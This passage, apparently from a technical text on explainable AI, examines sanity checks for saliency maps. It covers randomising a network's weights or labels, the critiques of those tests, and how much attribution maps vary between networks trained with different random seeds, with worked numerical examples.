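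Leaving out a pixel that the model used also makes a map less faithful. When the corner pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the stroke 0.9, the corner contributes 0.32 of the score of 2.12. A map of the stroke alone would be steadier as b varies, but it would omit the source of 15 percent of the score.

A model can also use a pixel consistently around one input even when the pixel is irrelevant to the task. At b = 0.5, far from the boundary at b = 0.1, the gradient for the corner pixel is 0.8 throughout the neighbourhood. The corner therefore counts as a stable aspect by the standard of local consistency and stays in the explanation. But the 0.8 is left over from the random starting weights, and with another seed it would have been −0.6.

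## Whether a saliency map depends on what was learned: randomised weights and labels

A stability test involves only one network, so it cannot show whether a map would look different if the network had learned nothing. A method that copies the image, for example, does equally well on the test whether or not the network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues therefore made two maps for each image, one with a normally trained network and one with a network whose learning they had destroyed. They took the idea from randomisation tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with a scrambled one.

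Adebayo and colleagues disrupted the learning in two ways. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, which removes everything it gained from training. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which breaks the link between the images and the right answers. As an example, they describe assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation for a scan stays the same after that, it did not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

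### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues used three kinds of network. The first was a plain network with layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, which reached 98.7 percent accuracy on MNIST. The second was a small convolutional network, which reached 99.2 percent. They also trained both on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The third was Inception v3, a much deeper convolutional network that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

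The main version of the test, called cascading randomisation, resets the weights of the final layer to small random numbers and recomputes the maps. It then does the same with each layer below in turn, until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. Another version resets one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, to test which layers a map depends on. The two versions gave matching results.

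Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the maps' values. For the photographs, they also used SSIM and a measure based on histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each 16-by-16 patch of a map. To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps with random noise. Every similarity score was within 0.005 of zero, so a high score indicates that two maps have something in common.

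The methods they tested include Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. If a pixel raises the score by 0.8 per unit of brightness through one hidden unit and lowers it by 0.6 through another, the gradient is 0.2, but Guided Backpropagation drops the negative part and gives 0.8. Its maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map.

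| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline of the object stays, signs are scrambled | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

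Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. For example, when a network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights. A doctor could not tell from the map whether the network had been trained.

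Grad-CAM passes less clearly than the table suggests. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, which may explain some of this similarity, but a researcher using only SSIM would probably have concluded that Grad-CAM failed.

### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained the same networks until the networks got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, so the networks could only memorise them, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps of these networks with the maps of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

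Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave the most misleading maps. The digit was still plainly visible in their maps for the network trained on shuffled labels, and Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

A failure on this test is easier to interpret than a pass. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on the labels. If it changes, the labels may not be the reason, because two networks trained on the correct labels with different seeds can also give different maps. The experiment would need such a pair as a baseline to isolate the effect of the labels.

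### The edge detector

Some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. On ImageNet photographs, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants matched that output most closely, and they also changed least in the randomisation tests. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in judging such maps. The edges of a bird coincide with what a person expects a bird classifier to use, so a map of edges looks like a good explanation.

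They also explain why a saliency map can show edges when the network's weights are random. Their example is a network that slides one small filter across the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of active units around it, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

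Suppose, for example, that a single row of pixels has brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, and that the random filter weights are 0.6, −0.9 and 0.2. The weights sum to −0.1, so in both uniform areas the filter's output is negative, the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero. Only the unit at the last dark pixel is on, because its output is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.10. The gradient map is therefore 0.6, −0.9 and 0.2 at the three pixels around the edge and zero everywhere else. Most random filters would mark the edge in some way, although one with only positive weights would not, because every unit would be on.

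This complicates the comparison with edge detectors. The edges in this example are a correct gradient of a network that responds to edges because of its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a user could learn something about the architecture from such a map, but not about what the network learned.

### Where the pictures and the numbers disagreed

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on how one compares the maps. The outline of the bird in an ImageNet photograph remained visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

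The disagreement goes back to a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, argued in their reply, *A Note about* (2018), that the similarity on MNIST came from two choices in the analysis.

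The first was to include the black pixels. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Once the signs are gone, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, and the maps agree about them automatically. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation is approximately

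$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1+p+p^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 percent are, so two unrelated networks would look almost identical by this measure.

The second choice was to ignore the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept absolute values but counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to around 0.4 once the output layer was random. It didn't fall further because both maps were still multiplied by the brightness of the image. Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, with no network involved, gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

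The linear model S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ shows the same effect. Suppose randomisation replaces its weights with −0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, and the input is again (0.1, 0, 1).

| Method | Trained | Random | Rank correlation, absolute | Rank correlation, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.7, 1.1) | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | (0.3, 0, 0.5) | (−0.04, 0, 1.1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

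When the signs of the values are ignored, gradient times input ranks the pixels identically for two models that have nothing in common, because pixel brightness determines the order.

Sundararajan and Taly also object to how the maps are drawn. Software usually stretches each map to the full range of brightness. As the weights became random, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores, S(x) − S(x′), approached zero. The stretching hides the fact that the map then has almost nothing left to explain.

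Adebayo and colleagues included both the signed and the absolute results in their later paper but still regard the pictures as a problem, because people usually look at the picture and don't compute a correlation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that how viewers read such maps needs more work. I think their correction settles that signed Integrated Gradients scores do depend on the weights for MNIST, although a picture of the absolute values can still mislead viewers.

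Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the outline that survives randomisation comes from multiplying by the input. They ran Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half its value with the factor. On MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels, the digit was visible in the maps only when the factor was included.

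They then ran the test on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The maps changed in both versions, and their median similarity to the original was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible outline to carry over into the map. The failure of Integrated Gradients on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves on text.

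Some of the change the test finds in a map after randomisation could be numerical error. In their experiments, random weights made the network's output less smooth, so the approximation of the integral became less accurate. Infidelity, an error measure, rose from 2.8 to over 1,000 after only two steps of randomisation, though the exact figure is hard to interpret because infidelity also depends on the size of the network's scores.

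The choice of measure still matters in recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested explanation methods on 28 images with a vision transformer, before and after randomising all its weights. Overlap here is the share of the top 10 percent of image patches that the maps from before and after randomisation have in common, and chance would give about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top patches |
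|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two maps treated as lists of numbers, so it is high for any two maps that are nearly uniform. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5. *qZACH-ViT* describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all the paper's measures, but the table does not quite support this, since Integrated Gradients also has the largest overlap of the three methods.

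### The single-object objection

The randomisation tests rely on a trained network and a random one using different parts of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this may not be true for MNIST. The digit is the only object in the picture, so a random network may respond to it too. A faithful method would then highlight the digit for both networks, and the similarity would not be evidence against the method. They suspect the same of ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object that is also the correct label.

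They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines which images the experimenter uses and also what the trained network learns, so the effect of training on the map cannot be separated from the effect of the task. Their solution is to compare the maps over several tasks. Writing E(x; M) for the map of image x under network M, Mₜ for a network trained on task t and M′ for a random one, they define the effect of training as

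$$\sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

where P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks such as recognising digits.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image, and applied the weight test to the gradient and Guided Backpropagation. In one task, they deleted half of the digit in a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.

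In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to classify the shape and another the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object it was trained to classify, and neither map looked like that of a random network.

The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs placed together, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon. Five classes, including espresso, determined the label, and five others, including baboon, were irrelevant. After fine-tuning, the network reached about 77 percent accuracy, and both methods highlighted only the espresso in the example pair. They highlighted both halves for a random network and for the original network before fine-tuning.

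So Guided Backpropagation failed the original test and passed the redesigned one. The evidence is example maps for two methods, but that is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation does not ignore the weights altogether. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) also concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

The result is less reassuring for someone who wants to debug an ordinary classifier. The owner of the bone X-ray network has one task, and on that task Guided Backpropagation's maps did not distinguish a trained network from a random one. Knowing that the method would work on a different task doesn't help the owner much. The redesigned test is also easy to pass, since a method only has to respond to training on some task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge this and think the requirement may be too weak to distinguish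 between existing methods.

The single-object objection does not explain why the gradient's maps changed on the original tasks. If both networks respond to the digit and the gradient is faithful, its maps should have stayed fairly similar too.

### Noisy maps and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that gradient maps do well on the randomisation test because they are noisy. They started from a conflict between that test and another evaluation, in which they covered the highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP found the important regions substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, but the order was roughly reversed in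 the randomisation test.

Noise lowers SSIM because one factor in the formula depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is close to zero when the scores are random. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so low similarity after randomisation could reflect either the loss of what the network had learned or noise already in the gradients.

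Another difficulty is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network working. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower, still trained part and g is the upper part with random weights. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this with LRP on VGG-16, a convolutional network, by randomising everything above the twelfth layer. The surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course were irrelevant in the maps from before and after randomisation, while the outline of a fish and the golf flagstick stood out in both.

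Strongly active units also tend to stay important when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues calculated that if two groups of units are the same size and one is at least ten times as active as the other, the less active group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more.

Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output unchanged past the next layers. Randomising a single layer of such a network may hardly affect it. In a 34-layer ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network itself had barely changed.

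Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right to me. The main finding about Guided Backpropagation still holds, since its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. But their recommendation undermines the argument that the gradient is better than LRP because its maps change more.

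They suggest repairing the test either by comparing the maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, or by subtracting the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both repairs would have to be adapted to each architecture, so they lose the main attraction of the original test, which is that anyone can apply it to any network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, recommends something simpler, repeating the randomisation several times in case two maps are similar by chance.

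*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed the explanation methods instead of the test. It computes scores for every possible label and sets a pixel to zero in one label's map if another label gives that pixel a stronger score of the same sign. With this change, gradient times input and LRP passed. The paper also called for less disruptive tests, because a network with a randomised layer or scrambled training data is very different from the networks people use.

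Researchers continue to apply the original test to new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps of SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. This could be a failure of the method, or it could be the effect that Binder and colleagues described, because all the convolutional layers were still trained. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised all the layers of a ResNet. The network's output then no longer depended on the image patches that LIME and SHAP switch on and off, so both methods returned a constant map, which counts as zero similarity by convention. That is the best possible result, but because it came from the collapse of the random network's output, it is little evidence of how well the two methods explain a trained network.

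### Following the maps through training

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, replaced the random network with partly trained networks, which people encounter in practice. They saved copies of each network from the first training epoch (one pass through the training data) to the last, and compared the saliency maps of these copies with those of the finished network. The early copies classify poorly because they have had little training.

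COSE combines two scores, both based on SSIM. The consistency score measures how similar a map stays when someone flips, shifts, blurs or brightens the image and the prediction remains the same. If the image was flipped, they flip the map back before comparing. The changes are much larger than those in a stability ratio, but the networks had seen the same kinds of changes in training. The sensitivity score is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases where the prediction did change, either because of a change to the image or because the map came from an earlier copy of the network. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

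$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Suppose method A has a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1, and method B has 0.5 for both. The ordinary average is 0.5 for each method, but the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.18 for A and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 for B. Method A's high consistency does not make up for its low sensitivity to changes in the network. A uniformly grey map would have a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and pure noise would have roughly the reverse, so both would score about zero. COSE therefore gives low scores both to noisy maps that do well on the weight test and to constant maps that do well on a stability test.

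Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on five image datasets, none of them MNIST, using convolutional networks and vision transformers. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score at 64.7 percent, followed by a variant of Integrated Gradients at 63.2 percent. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 61.3 percent, LIME 60.1 percent and SmoothGrad 57.9 percent. Grad-CAM and LIME maps also became more similar to the final map as the network's accuracy improved, as one would hope if they track learning.

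Grad-CAM did badly on some networks trained to distinguish 200 species of birds. With a ResNet, it scored 44.0 percent, while Integrated Gradients scored 60.1 percent. Daroya and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor results to the large areas it highlights, which make small differences hard to see.

The single-object objection applies here as well. COSE lowers a method's score if the map stays the same while the prediction changes. But a half-trained network may already rely on a bird's head and still predict the wrong species. A faithful map would then highlight the head both before and after the prediction changes, and COSE would penalise the method for insensitivity.

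### Random networks and newer tools

Researchers have since applied the random-weights check to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the internal activity of a language model as a small number of active "features" that people hope correspond to concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature in words and used the description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. However, features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens (words or parts of words), while those from the later layers of trained models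 responded to a wider range. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine, so that a finding about a trained network counts only if it is clearly stronger than what the same analysis finds in a random one.

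## Whether networks trained with different random seeds give the same maps

Randomising a network's weights destroys what it has learned, whereas a network retrained with a new seed does the task about as well as the original. Anyone who reads a saliency map as information about the task will therefore expect the two trained networks' maps to look much the same. Watson and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and chest X-rays.

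For MNIST, they trained six kinds of model: the plain network with two middle layers, a small convolutional network with one convolutional layer, another with two, GaborNet, ResNet18 and a support vector machine (SVM). GaborNet is the network with one convolutional layer, except that its first layer can learn only Gabor filters, striped patterns that imitate early processing in human vision. ResNet18 is a much deeper convolutional network, and an SVM is an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. They also trained two ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks.

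They trained each kind repeatedly, changing the seed, the order of the training images or, for the networks that used it, the dropout rate. They kept the same split between training and test images. They then computed SHAP maps for most of the models and Integrated Gradients maps for some.

### Telling networks apart by their maps

The classifier that Watson and colleagues used to tell two networks' maps apart was a logistic regression. It adds up the pixel scores, using weights that it learns, and predicts network a or network b from the total. Writing M for its accuracy and α for the number of pairs of networks, the consistency is

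$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5|$$

For four two-layer convolutional networks that differed only in their seeds, the accuracies (M) for the six pairs were 0.973, 0.978, 0.975, 0.979, 0.974 and 0.975, with an average of 0.976. The average of 2|M − 0.5| is 0.951, and subtracting this from 1 gives a consistency of 0.049. The published consistency for all the seed comparisons of this architecture is 0.056.

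| Model | Data | Method | Consistency | Implied accuracy of telling maps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Plain network | MNIST | SHAP | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| One-layer convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| GaborNet | MNIST | SHAP | 0 | 1 |
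| ResNet18 | MNIST | SHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.92 |

These figures combine all the training changes, but consistency varied little with the type of change. For the two-layer convolutional network, it was 0.05 for changes to the data order, 0.06 for the seed and 0.09 for the dropout rate.

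The SVM is the exception. Its maps were far harder to tell apart from run to run than those of the ResNets, even though its accuracy varied more (a standard deviation of 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.06), so similar accuracy is a poor guide to similar maps. An SVM's training problem has a single best solution, whereas training a neural network can lead to many different ones. Watson and colleagues conclude that the randomness of network training is the likely cause of the inconsistent maps.

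Watson and colleagues used 77,483 chest X-rays, just under half of which had a label for oedema, a build-up of fluid. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pretrained deep convolutional network, to an accuracy of about 76 percent. For three randomly chosen images, the SHAP maps of two networks fine-tuned this way differed in the lungs and heart, which matter for the diagnosis, and in the background. Watson and colleagues suspect that each network had learned different relevant features and different spurious ones.

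They also looked for a cause inside the MNIST networks and found that the final layers of networks with different seeds were very similar, but the middle layers were not. They argue that similar final layers produce similar predictions, while the maps differ because they depend on the whole network. This explanation is incomplete, because exact SHAP values and Integrated Gradients depend only on the scores that a network gives to images. Two networks with entirely different middle layers would get identical maps if they gave every possible image the same scores. The networks must therefore score some images differently, most likely ones that training never covered, such as the partly hidden digits that SHAP uses or the darkened digits on the path of Integrated Gradients.

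### What a consistency near zero means

Two networks can have a consistency score near zero even when their maps are almost identical. Suppose the maps differ at only one pixel, where the first network's value is always 0 and the second's is always 0.001. A classifier can identify the network every time by checking whether that pixel exceeds 0.0005, so the consistency is 0, although no viewer could see the difference.

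Real scores vary from image to image, so a single pixel is less useful to the classifier, but the classifier can combine many pixels. Suppose the second network's scores at n pixels are higher on average by a fifth of their standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, the best classifier has an accuracy of Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Pixels that differ | Accuracy | Consistency |
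|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 784 | 0.997 | 0.005 |

The shift at each pixel is equally small in every row. With 400 such pixels, the consistency is about what Watson and colleagues found for their convolutional networks. Their maps may have differed by much more than this, because the score shows only that a classifier can detect a difference. The score also depends on the number of pixels and the number of maps the classifier learns from, so the higher score for chest X-rays does not establish that those maps were more alike than the MNIST ones.

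A high score can mislead too, because the classifier never compares two maps of the same image. For example, one network might score a pixel at +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, while the other network does the reverse. The two disagree about every image, but both sets of maps contain equal numbers of +1 and −1, so a classifier given only this pixel can do no better than chance, and the consistency is 1. A method that returned fresh random noise for every image would also score 1. We would expect nearly identical maps to give a score like the SVM's 0.94, but the score alone doesn't prove that the maps were nearly identical.

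Watson and colleagues deliberately chose a sensitive measure. They rejected cosine similarity and root mean squared error because they judged that neither could detect the small changes that interested them. They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and got values between 0.89 and 0.99 for the same six pairs of networks. Like their chosen measure, this statistic does not reflect how far apart the scores are. It reaches 1 even when every score in one set is 0 and every score in the other is 0.001.

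Significance tests were not used because every p-value rounded to zero, which made it impossible to rank the architectures. The classifier's scores also can't show whether GaborNet or ResNet18 is worse, because both scored exactly 0.

### How much the maps fluctuate

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the size of the differences directly. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks from different random starting weights on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. All 30 had an accuracy between 87.4 and 89.1 percent. For each photograph, they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the 30 scores at every pixel, and took the ratio of their overall sizes:

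$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio is 1 when the part the networks share is as large as the part that varies. Each map is μ plus a fluctuation independent of the other network's, so the dot product of two maps averages ‖μ‖², while the squared length of one map averages ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². The cosine similarity between two networks' maps should therefore be around SNR²/(1 + SNR²).

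| Method (ResNet18, Imagenette) | SNR | Implied cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

DeepLIFT, the only new method here, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the difference back to the pixels. For the gradient, the noise was about 70 percent larger than the signal. Woerl and colleagues repeated the measurements with two other architectures, VGG19 and ResNet101, and on CIFAR-10. SHAP had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio in all six combinations of architecture and dataset, and only Grad-CAM's ratio ever exceeded 1.

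These differences are large, unlike the hypothetical one-pixel difference that can produce a consistency of zero. In some photographs, two networks' gradient maps highlighted areas that barely overlapped. Woerl and colleagues picked those examples by hand for their variability, but they computed the ratios on whole validation sets, or on random samples of them for the slower methods. They found no link between the ratio for an image and the quality of the prediction, so a confident classification does not guarantee a repeatable map.

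Grad-CAM leads partly because it sets negative scores to zero, so its scores can't cancel in the average. The other methods give positive and negative scores, which cancel when networks disagree. A method that ignored the network and filled each map with random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29 at each pixel, which gives a ratio of 1.73 and a cosine similarity of 0.75. Grad-CAM's best ratio on CIFAR-10 is lower, at 1.59.

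Some other evidence does favour Grad-CAM. Woerl and colleagues also compared the maps for four photographs by structural similarity, which includes the covariance between maps, and the methods ranked in much the same order, except that LIME did worse. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* used ordinary correlation, which subtracts the mean of each map. Across ten seeds per architecture, its Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent. Its LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85, much higher than one would predict from Woerl and colleagues' ratio. The amount of training noise therefore depends on the networks and the task as well as the method.

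Woerl and colleagues looked for the source of the noise by training small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, with one to four convolutional layers and between 4 and 128 filters, repeating each design 20 times. Wider networks had steadier gradients, with the ratio growing roughly as the square root of the width, and deeper ones had noisier gradients. Adding a nonlinear step such as ReLU caused the largest drop in the ratio. The simplest linear networks, whose training problem has no separate local solutions to get stuck in, did best by a wide margin, which fits the SVM result. Watson and colleagues saw no real link between a network's size and its consistency, but most of their scores were close to zero, so they had little chance of seeing one.

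The jumps in ReLU gradients are probably not the main reason. Replacing the ReLUs in VGG19 with a smooth function made no qualitative difference.

The starting weights account for only part of the differences between maps. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and left the other random choices free, the ratio for the gradient rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Even that may overstate the improvement, because any artefact of those particular weights now appears in all the maps and counts as signal. Changing the training procedure had an effect of similar size: networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.59 in the main experiment.

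Woerl and colleagues reduce the artefacts by averaging the maps of many independently trained networks. This divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, which would take SHAP from 0.39 to 2.1. The averaged map describes what the networks have in common and may not be true of any one of them. In the stray-pixel classifier, the corner entry of the gradient map is 0.8 under one seed and −0.6 under another, so the average of 0.1 is wrong for both networks. Averaging also does not remove artefacts that all the networks share because of their architecture or training settings.

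### Noise from training and noise from the explainer

The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't separate training noise from the noise of random sampling in LIME and SHAP, so sampling could account for part of SHAP's poor result.

An experimenter can separate the method's own noise from the variation due to training by also running the method repeatedly on a single network. Suppose a pixel's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 over repeated runs on one network and 0.5 over runs on different networks. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add, and training contributes a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4.

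Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, varied the network's seed and the explanation method's seed separately. The networks used students' clicks in four online courses to predict whether they would pass. The explanation method, a counterfactual one, looks for small changes in a student's behaviour that would alter the prediction and scores each type of behaviour accordingly. For each course, Swamy trained five networks with different seeds and explained the predictions for 100 students. Swamy then ran the explanation method five times, with different seeds, on the best of the five networks.

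Changing the network's random seed changed the importance scores a lot. Changing the explainer's seed had much less effect, and almost none for two of the courses. In one course, the time a student spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 for one network and 0.00 for another. The networks were about equally accurate, so a teacher would have had no obvious reason to choose between them.

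Swamy also asked 15 education researchers about such disagreements. All of them believed that two teaching assistants could agree that a student was struggling but give different reasons. Three couldn't imagine two models with the same architecture doing this, although it happened in the experiment.

The small share of explainer noise applies to one method, and LIME behaves differently. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, kept the networks fixed and changed only the settings of the explanation methods. For a photograph of a matchstick, LIME produced a different map under each of three random seeds. Occlusion maps changed with the size of the patch, and SmoothGrad maps with the number of noisy copies. These changes barely affected the explanations' average accuracy over a whole dataset, so a method can look reliable on such a benchmark even when its map of a particular image depends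 on an arbitrary setting.

An explainer can also make two networks look more alike than they are. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a substantially different classifier, a version trained to ignore small deliberate changes to an image. They measured how similar the ordinary network's map was to the other network's gradient map. With both networks unchanged, switching the ordinary network's map from the gradient to Guided Backpropagation raised the average structural similarity from 0.24 to 0.38, and SmoothGrad raised it by up to 1.4 times as the number of noisy copies grew. Good agreement across seeds may likewise come from smoothing in the method.

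The choice of examples to average over can add a third kind of variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked features by their average SHAP scores and checked how often the order of each pair flipped between models. It found that 37 percent of the pairs were unstable when each seed came with a new split into training and test data, compared with 23 percent when only the seed changed. The paper attributes the difference to the change in test sets, but a new split also changes the training data.

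### Coarse explanations and fine ones

Maps from different networks can differ in individual pixels but still agree in outline. If the noise in 16 neighbouring pixels is independent and the signal is the same in all of them, averaging them improves the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold, which would raise SHAP's from 0.39 to about 1.5. Averaging helps little if neighbouring pixels share the same noise, for example because one network relies on a dog's head and another on its legs. Woerl and colleagues saw both kinds of noise. The networks seemed to focus on different features of the object, and the maps also contained background noise.

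*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* uses this kind of averaging to detect shortcuts. It divides Grad-CAM maps into blocks, ranks the blocks in each image by importance, and takes the median rank of each block over the test set. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which hair colour almost always went with gender. If its ranking of blocks resembles that of a network trained to recognise gender, it has probably learned to use gender as a shortcut. The correlations between such rankings stayed nearly the same when the experimenters retrained all the networks with new seeds. This may be partly because all the networks started from the same kind of pretrained weights. A stable correlation between two rankings also doesn't show that the maps of individual images are stable.

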